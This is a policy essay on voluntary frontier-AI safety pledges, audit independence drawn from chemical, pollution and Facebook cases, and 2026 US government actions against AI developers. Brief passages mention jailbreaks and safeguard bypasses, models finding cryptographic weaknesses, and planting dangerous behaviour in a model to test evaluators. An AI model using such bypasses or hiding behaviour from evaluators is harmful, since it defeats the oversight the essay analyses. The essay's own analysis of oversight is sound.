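Two more sets of promises followed within ten weeks. The Paris Call of November 9, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, restores some of what the accord omits. Developers promised to inform the public about known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and build ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository in standard formats. Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of web pages to compare companies, which outsiders will not need to do if somebody builds the repository. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French presidency's announcement gave no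 timetable or sanctions.

King Charles III launched the ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on December 4. They include leaving decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care to humans. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), AI companies helped to draft the principles, and the BBC reported that the companies agreed to them, but none formally signed. The principles have no reporting requirement and contain almost nothing that an auditor could test. According to the launch statement quoted in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge them as a failed attempt at one.

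### What changed in practice

The clearest change is that companies now describe their safety work in similar terms. Their frameworks have different names, such as "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy", but most cover two to four of the same risk areas and set out thresholds and safeguards. This similarity makes it possible to compare them and has helped legislators. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, while the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to give regulators one. The Seoul promise gained some legal force only after legislatures acted.

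Soon after the 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The six members averaged 74% in the study of the 2023 commitments, against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum published technical advice on meeting such commitments, which may have helped its members score higher. But the members are large or specialised developers with more safety staff, and they signed the pledge first, so membership may have had little to do with their scores.

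Government access to models grew more slowly. By the end of 2024, only two of the 16 companies had earned the point for sharing information with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important companies, earned it by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

There is less evidence that the pledges strengthened internal teams. Only Google and Inflection earned the 2023 point for empowering trust and safety staff. In the later study of frameworks, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. AI Central thought every signatory of the September accord already had all four layers. If so, some hadn't documented them well, since Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, Meta 15% and xAI 16%.

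### What defenders and critics make of the record

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Londono, who is outside the industry, also sees it as a positive step in many ways towards a standard the industry could use to regulate itself, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

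The compliance studies give defenders of voluntary commitments some support. The average company had documented about half of what it promised in 2023, without any threat of a penalty. Twelve competitors published safety frameworks within a few years of the idea being invented, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign in Seoul, had not published frameworks. That is consistent with the promise having made a difference, although companies that already intended to publish were probably more willing to sign.

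Critics look at which promises companies kept. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not reliably reflect what their companies did. In the 2023 scores, every company reported its models' capabilities, but fewer than a third reported safety evaluations. This pattern is consistent with companies mainly keeping promises that also help sell their products. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

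The critics have the stronger argument on enforcement. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks in 2026 as American and European legal deadlines approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. The effect of the law is hard to separate from that of growing experience, but no similar improvement is visible among the companies that ignored the Seoul promise. Mistral had not published its framework when the researchers counted, but it was still allowed to sign the Paris Call.

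## What other industries show about pledges, audits and enforcement

The studies of AI companies' commitments mostly counted published documents, because outsiders can't easily measure how safe a developer is. In some older industries, researchers could measure what companies did after making a promise, such as how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released. Their results give little support to pledges without enforcement, and also show that a legally required audit can fail.

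### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people blamed the industry as a whole, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

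The codes named areas for companies to work on but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

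King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of these companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business and measured how far the real figure was from the prediction, so that they could compare a large paint factory with other large paint factories.

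In 1990 members were dirtier than their size and products would predict. They then improved 0.045 standard deviations a year more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which compared each company only with itself over time, members still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Together, the results suggest that membership did not speed up improvement and may have been associated with slower improvement.

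The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care but by less than two points among its members. Without that comparison, the overall fall could have been mistaken for proof that Responsible Care worked.

The study has limits. Its main model explained only about 7% of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions change abruptly when a factory has an accident or installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. If so, they were cleaner in 1990 than they looked and had less room to improve. The data cover only toxic releases, so members may have done better in other areas, such as emergency planning.

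King and Lenox argue that the programme worked as a "smoke screen". A company with poor practices could join, look much like the careful members, and point to its membership after an accident. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others.

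By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal government report credited this research with directly helping the programme. But King and Lenox could do the research only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

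### Self-policing under the Clean Air Act

Responsible Care had no inspectors of its own. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines promises that companies made to a regulator with inspectors, the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself. The study followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which later complied better.

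Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

Surveillance helped and threats didn't, possibly because a threatened company can end the threat by promising something, whereas an inspector who keeps coming back will notice if nothing has changed. Close inspection of competitors probably helps because a company that spends money on compliance then has less reason to fear that a careless rival will undercut it.

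This result counts against Wu's defence of agency threats, since a company with no intention of changing may respond to a threat with a quick promise. It fits responsive regulation better, because Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted regulators to begin with persuasion. But nobody assigned inspections or threats at random. Regulators tend to threaten companies they already suspect, and a well-run company may be more likely to come forward unprompted. We therefore can't tell from the study exactly how much compliance would improve if an agency doubled its inspections.

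Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations. They found that facilities with bad records often didn't follow through on their commitments, and they see this as a substantial limit on using self-regulation to reform struggling companies.

### The auditors of Gujarat

An agency with too few inspectors can require companies to hire outside auditors. Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has done this since 1996. Plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. For each audit, a private firm visits the plant three times, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

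Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could lose the client, while one known for leniency could attract more clients. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the board gave the reports only a cursory review because it didn't believe them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

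Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for those plants for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
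- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the college staff to both groups of plants and compared the staff's readings with the auditors'.

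| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the check visit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. For particulate air pollution, ordinary auditors had reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The check visits found only 19% in that range.

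Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the reformed plants. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and didn't depend on finding more honest ones. Higher pay alone can't explain the change, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and still invented the readings. The average fee had also risen by only 21,000 rupees, less than the roughly 26,000 that the researchers estimated real measurements cost per audit.

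About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The board's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When it found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, it used its most severe measures (closure warnings and disconnection from utilities) less than 10% of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it used them over 70% of the time. A truthful report was therefore much more likely to bring severe measures against a very dirty plant than a slightly dirty one, and only the very dirty plants responded.

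The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for some of the fall in pollution. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but Duflo and colleagues give evidence that those readings were genuine. They also warn that over a longer period the people checking the auditors' work might start to collude with them.

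### The FTC's order against Facebook

A binding order can have the same weakness as Gujarat's ordinary audits. When someone installed an app on Facebook, Facebook also gave the app's developer data about that person's friends. People who had limited their posts to "Friends" had little reason to suspect this, because the setting that stopped it was on a separate page. The FTC called this deceptive, and Facebook settled the case by accepting the 2012 order.

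The order banned Facebook from misrepresenting how far users could control their data. It also required a privacy programme and an assessment every two years by a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional", who had to certify that the company's privacy controls were working. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which carried out the 2017 assessment (PwC, 2018). The Daily Herald reported that PwC did not appear to catch marketers, political consultants and others taking profile data without users' knowledge.

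The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that, about four months after the order took effect, Facebook removed a warning from its privacy page that friends could share a user's information with apps, though the sharing continued. According to the complaint, Facebook announced in April 2014 that developers would no longer get friends' data, but privately let dozens of them keep collecting it, some until June 2018. The complaint also alleges that Facebook enforced its rules against app developers partly according to how much money they brought in, and never told the assessor or the FTC that it did so. Facebook settled, so no court tested these allegations at trial.

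If the allegation about enforcement is right, it shows how an honest assessor can miss a serious problem. An assessor who asks whether Facebook has a policy for punishing developers who misuse data will find one. To learn that the company was lenient with profitable developers, the assessor would have to examine individual cases, including some that Facebook did not want to discuss.

The $5 billion penalty in 2019 came to a little under five weeks of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *In re Facebook, Inc*, the statement of the FTC majority, defended the settlement as far more than the agency could expect to win in court years later. The settlement also changed the assessments:

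- Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice, as JD Supra explains.
- The assessor must gather facts independently and can't rely primarily on what management says, according to Hunton's *FTC Announces Record-Breaking Facebook Settlement Order*.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, and management can't attend their meetings.
- Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification, according to the press release by the FTC (2019).

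The 2012 order let the government seek a penalty, which a pledge alone would not have done. But the assessments meant to reveal problems early did little to help, and users went unprotected for years. The legal dispute has lasted even longer, and in November 2024 the FTC was still issuing decisions on its power to modify the order, according to its case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

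### What makes an audit independent

Even an honest, skilled auditor can produce a useless report if the arrangements around the audit are bad. The table lists those arrangements for each case.

| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who received the report | What followed a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nobody, since companies assessed themselves | The company | The trade association | Offers of help and pressure from other members |
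| Clean Air Act inspections | The regulator | The government | The regulator | Possible legal penalties |
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant | The plant | The plant and the board | Usually little, because the board distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The plant and the board | Severe penalties, mostly for the dirtiest plants |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook | Facebook | Facebook and the FTC | Possible penalties, but the assessor missed the problem |
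| Facebook, 2019 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | A board committee, the FTC and the Justice Department | Possible penalties, including personal ones for false certification |

An independent audit seems to need five conditions:

1. **The company can't freely choose or dismiss the auditor.** Otherwise it can look for a lenient one.
2. **The fee covers the real work and doesn't depend on the result.** A very low price is a warning that nobody is taking measurements.
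3. **Somebody checks the auditor.** Gujarat's check visits covered only a fifth of readings, but the auditors didn't know which ones.
4. **The auditor collects the evidence.** This includes evidence that the company hasn't offered.
5. **The report goes to somebody who can act on it and does.** The company then has a reason to fix problems before the audit.

The evidence for the first three is the strongest because it comes from a randomised experiment, although the experiment tested them together. The fourth rests mainly on a single case, Facebook, as described in the government's own complaint. The fifth rests on how Gujarat's plants responded to the board's penalties and on Short and Toffel's finding on surveillance.

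Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator had better information, whether or not the public saw it, so publication isn't on the list. But a regulator can lose interest, as Gujarat's board did with the ordinary audits, and nobody else can take over if the reports are secret. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" such as journalists and campaign groups could also apply pressure, for which they would need at least a summary of the findings.

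### How much of this applies to frontier AI

Frontier AI has few developers, which might help pledges work better than they did among more than a hundred chemical companies. King and Lenox compare Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The sociologist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer companies to oversee, and they competed less because the government regulated their market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

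Frontier AI and nuclear power both have few companies, but they have little else in common. AI developers compete fiercely, and no US agency has a general power to halt a model that an industry body considers dangerous. The developers share a reputation, since one disaster would hurt them all, but chemical companies also shared one after Bhopal.

A small industry also makes it harder to keep auditors independent. The researchers in Gujarat could draw on 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only four organisations could test a frontier model properly, a developer would soon get to know all of them, and an evaluator with five possible clients would have strong reason not to offend any of them. Random assignment would then help less than a central fund that collected a fee from every developer and paid evaluators regardless of their findings. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer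 assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator probably would. They also expect auditors in a concentrated market to care more about their reputation, but add that recent American financial history shows this concern isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

Measurement is the biggest difference between pollution audits and AI evaluations. Two teams with the same equipment can sample a plant's wastewater a few days apart and expect similar results. Two teams testing a model for hacking ability may get very different results if one has better tools or more time, or if the developer updates the model between their visits. A check visit would need a frozen copy of the model and a record of how the first team tested it. A regulator could also test the evaluators by planting a dangerous behaviour in a model and seeing whether they find it. Duflo and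 colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

Even good tests would miss the harms that matter most, because nobody can measure whether a safeguard has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Auditors will therefore often check procedures, such as whether a company has a safety team and a plan for dangerous models. Companies can pass these checks without achieving any particular level of safety, much as chemical companies could satisfy codes that required no specific results. The September 2026 accord has this weakness because its four layers specify who should do the checking but not what level of safety is required.

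Some AI failures are common enough to count, though. Developers could report how often an agent broke into a system without permission, how often users got around a safeguard, and how long each problem took to fix. These figures would do for AI roughly what the Toxics Release Inventory did for chemicals, but only if every developer had to report them the same way. If only a pledge's signatories reported, nobody could tell whether signing made a difference. Companies that looked harder for incidents would also appear worse, as may have happened to Responsible Care members, so auditors would have to check how thoroughly each company searched.

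Short and Toffel's results are harder to apply because the facilities they studied had promised to comply with existing legal limits, and US law sets few limits for frontier models. Still, their finding about threats is a reason to be cautious about promises developers make under White House pressure, especially since no inspectors routinely check whether developers keep them.

Facebook's case may be the closest match for AI audits because the assessor had to judge a large software company that controlled most of the evidence. An auditor who sees only an AI developer's finished reports could easily miss a failed test that staff left out, or an exception that a manager granted to meet a launch date. To find these, the auditor would need test logs, earlier drafts and private interviews with staff. Like Facebook's 2019 order, the accord provides for an outside auditor and a committee of independent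 directors. But it gives no public body a say in choosing the auditor, and it doesn't penalize executives for false reports. The FTC got those terms from Facebook only after it could allege that the company had violated an earlier order.

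## A request, a letter and a designation: US interventions in 2026

The FTC took seven years after its first order against Facebook to impose a penalty. In 2026 other parts of the US government intervened with AI developers far more quickly, using three different procedures. In February and March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two statutes. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding letter about two of its models. Late in the year the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, asked several developers to pause some of their research.

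### The NSA's request

The request, which became public in early December, concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that their best models were improving at the relevant mathematics much faster than expected. The companies could not yet break the encryption in use, but thought they might be close if they used enough computing power. The NSA then asked them to temporarily suspend this work, according to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish account of reporting by Axios. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* names only OpenAI and Anthropic and describes a narrower request, that they limit such research to small, tightly defined teams that coordinated closely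 with the agency.

Neither account mentions a statute, an end date or a penalty for refusing. But there is fairly good evidence of a real problem. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, although he saw no immediate danger.

On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and that they had restricted internal access to the findings. The statement announced no pause. The White House endorsed the statement and praised cooperation between government and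 industry.

This is an unusually strong case for an informal request. A published order with detailed findings would have shown attackers where to look, and a public comment period would have made no sense. The companies also volunteered the information, and they might volunteer less if every such report led to an order. Wu's argument for acting before the facts are settled applies much better here than in the case of the bamboo shirts.

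Outsiders can't tell whether the request worked because, according to the Turkish account, nobody knows which companies complied. A company that agreed to use a small team could quietly enlarge it in January, and a laboratory in another country may have received no request. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point in December, arguing against slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

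The NSA could also have kept the mathematics secret and still published how long the pause was to last, who would decide when to end it, and whether the companies had agreed. Axios reported that the agency examines unreleased models more widely than the public knew and has sometimes slowed their development. If the report is correct, this request was one of several.

### Two executive orders and a 90-minute deadline

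After the White House abandoned its May order on voluntary testing, the President signed a different order on June 2 that also kept testing voluntary. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use.

Anthropic had described the model's safeguards as stricter than ideal, and said that Britain's AI testing institute had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards. It had also begun keeping users' data for 30 days to help it spot attacks. But it conceded that it probably couldn't rule out a universal jailbreak completely.

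According to an account in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the dispute began when Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, raised concerns with the government. Officials took the concerns to Anthropic, which reportedly dismissed them. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay releasing its new models and that Anthropic had declined. By these accounts, the government tried persuasion first, as Ayres and Braithwaite advise.

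On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. The department relied on its export control powers, which let it restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology. Giving a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the order applied to users based on their nationality rather than their location.

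Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It probably had little choice, because a company that sells access online doesn't usually know its customers' nationalities, and it could hardly have checked them in 90 minutes. The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too, including any who were using the models to fix security flaws. The department withdrew the letter on June 30, 18 days after sending it.

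Unnamed officials said the letter was a response to a way around the model's safeguards. One could fairly argue that the letter was justified because a foreign intelligence service could do a lot of damage in a few days with a model that is good at hacking. The company had refused to wait, and officials had no general statutory power to hold back a release. On this argument, a week's notice would have encouraged hostile users to act before the deadline.

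That argument supports acting quickly, but it doesn't explain the official silence afterwards. Once the models were off, the department could have sent Anthropic its evidence the next day and published a summary within a week. It would then have had to answer Bailey's point about older models with the same weakness and Frazier's doubts about its legal authority. Anthropic couldn't use the usual procedure to force an answer, because Congress exempted decisions under the main export control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. One customer has sued over the letter.

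As far as is known, the letter produced fuller compliance than the NSA's request. But other developers learned very little from it, because a company that wanted to avoid a similar letter couldn't find out which test result had triggered this one or what had changed by June 30.

### From a contract dispute to a designation

The Pentagon's designation involved far more procedure, although most of it came after the decision. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

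The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In a March statement, Anthropic said that it did not want any part in operational decisions and that its only concerns were the two exceptions.

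On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's leaders and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This was an agency threat of the sort Noah describes. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

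Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, then finished a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on Tuesday, and Anthropic received notice on Wednesday. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Hegseth used two statutes, each of which led to a different court. The first, section 3252, covers the Pentagon's most sensitive systems. The second, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology purchases across the government, though Hegseth applied it only to the Pentagon.

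| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company first | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest demands immediate action |
| Other safeguards | Written finding that milder measures won't do, with an explanation to Congress | Written finding that milder measures won't do |
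| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

### How Judge Lin weighed the need for notice

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives on March 26. Anthropic won most of its claims in her final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These included the claim that the government had denied it due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes away something important.

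Courts decide how much procedure is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, and told judges in later cases to weigh:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the procedure used, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
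3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

In a hypothetical case, a wrong designation would cost a company $2 billion, and three days' notice would cut the chance of a mistake from 40% to 10%. Notice would then prevent $600 million of expected harm, and the government could justify skipping it only if a three-day delay risked something worse. Judges don't make this calculation, and nobody can put a price on a weapon that fails in combat, but the example shows why the justification for skipping notice depends so much on whether the government really needs to act quickly.

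Damage to a company's reputation isn't enough on its own to establish an interest protected by due process. The government must also take away something the company had a legal right to, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". The Supreme Court applied the idea in 1971 to a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and barred anyone from selling them liquor. Lin found both elements because the government had publicly labelled Anthropic an adversary and the company had lost its right to compete for federal work. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her own order had blocked the measures by then.

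Michael's memo was the only analysis behind the designation. His main worry was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic told the court that it gives the Pentagon a finished copy of the model, and after that can't alter the copy, shut it down or see what anyone types into it. It said an update requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before deciding whether to use it.

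The government offered no evidence against this. Michael had repeated the claim about interference during operations in a sworn statement on March 17, but his next statement, on March 24, left it out and discussed only the risk in future updates. It took about two weeks of litigation to remove the memo's central factual claim, which Anthropic's engineers could have corrected in an afternoon if anyone had shown them the memo.

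The government's second concern was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a new version. Lin answered that the Pentagon already tests each version and controls when to install it, so it had time to hear from the company first.

Lin accepted that the government's interest in responding to an emergency can justify acting before giving notice. If officials plan to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money, for example, a warning would let the group move it. She found no comparable danger in this case. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after Hegseth signed the designation. Secrecy didn't prevent notice either, since the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

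The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court after the designation, and pointed out that section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose. Lin agreed that the government could often use the statute without prior notice, for instance against a foreign company with no constitutional rights. But she said an American company with a large federal business was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it in writing before the designation took effect.

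The February 24 ultimatum makes her conclusion more persuasive. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms or be punished, and according to an undisputed account of the meeting he said nothing about the models being insecure. The Pentagon could have told Anthropic about its security concerns in those three days, but it gave no notice of the alleged risk.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards that section 3252 and its own regulations do require. Hegseth wrote that milder measures were not available, but the record contains no discussion of any. In his six letters to congressional committees, he omitted the explanation that the statute requires. The regulations require a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but Michael, a party to the contract dispute, wrote it instead. The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that a fuller analysis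 might have changed Hegseth's mind.

Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and that section 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business between Anthropic and military contractors. But Lin rejected the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

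Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the words "national security" can't end a court's review. But he argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change supplier, but it's harder to see why it would justify banning a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

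Another objection is that the factual error may not have mattered. In a June decision, the Pentagon said that the designation had not depended on any particular understanding of Anthropic's access to deployed models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026). Anthropic called this revisionist, and the memo supports Anthropic because it emphasizes the danger of interference during operations. Still, an official who has already announced a final decision on social media might not change it even if an engineer corrected the memo.

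### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

Anthropic did much worse in Washington, where on April 8 three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered whether it was lawful. Their order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money couldn't repair, but weighed this against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The US-Israeli war on Iran had begun on February 28, the day after the social media posts. At the May hearing, two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

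Those two formed the majority on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Much of his reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". The majority held that training restrictions into Claude, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating the product's design even if the motive is good. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, which requires an adversary. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they thought courts should favour the government where the law was ambiguous because of the national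 security stakes.

The statute gave the government a procedural advantage that it lacked in California. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the agency acts. But the head of the agency can delay both after finding that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and must then provide them as soon as practicable. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that Hegseth made that finding on March 3. The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it.

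How promptly the government informed Anthropic depends on whether the notice or the determination counts. The notice reached Anthropic on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination. The determination didn't arrive until March 19, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic (2026)). That was ten days after Anthropic sued, and the same day the government filed its arguments against suspending the designation. Until then, Anthropic could start preparing a reply from the short notice, but it couldn't rebut the analysis in the determination.

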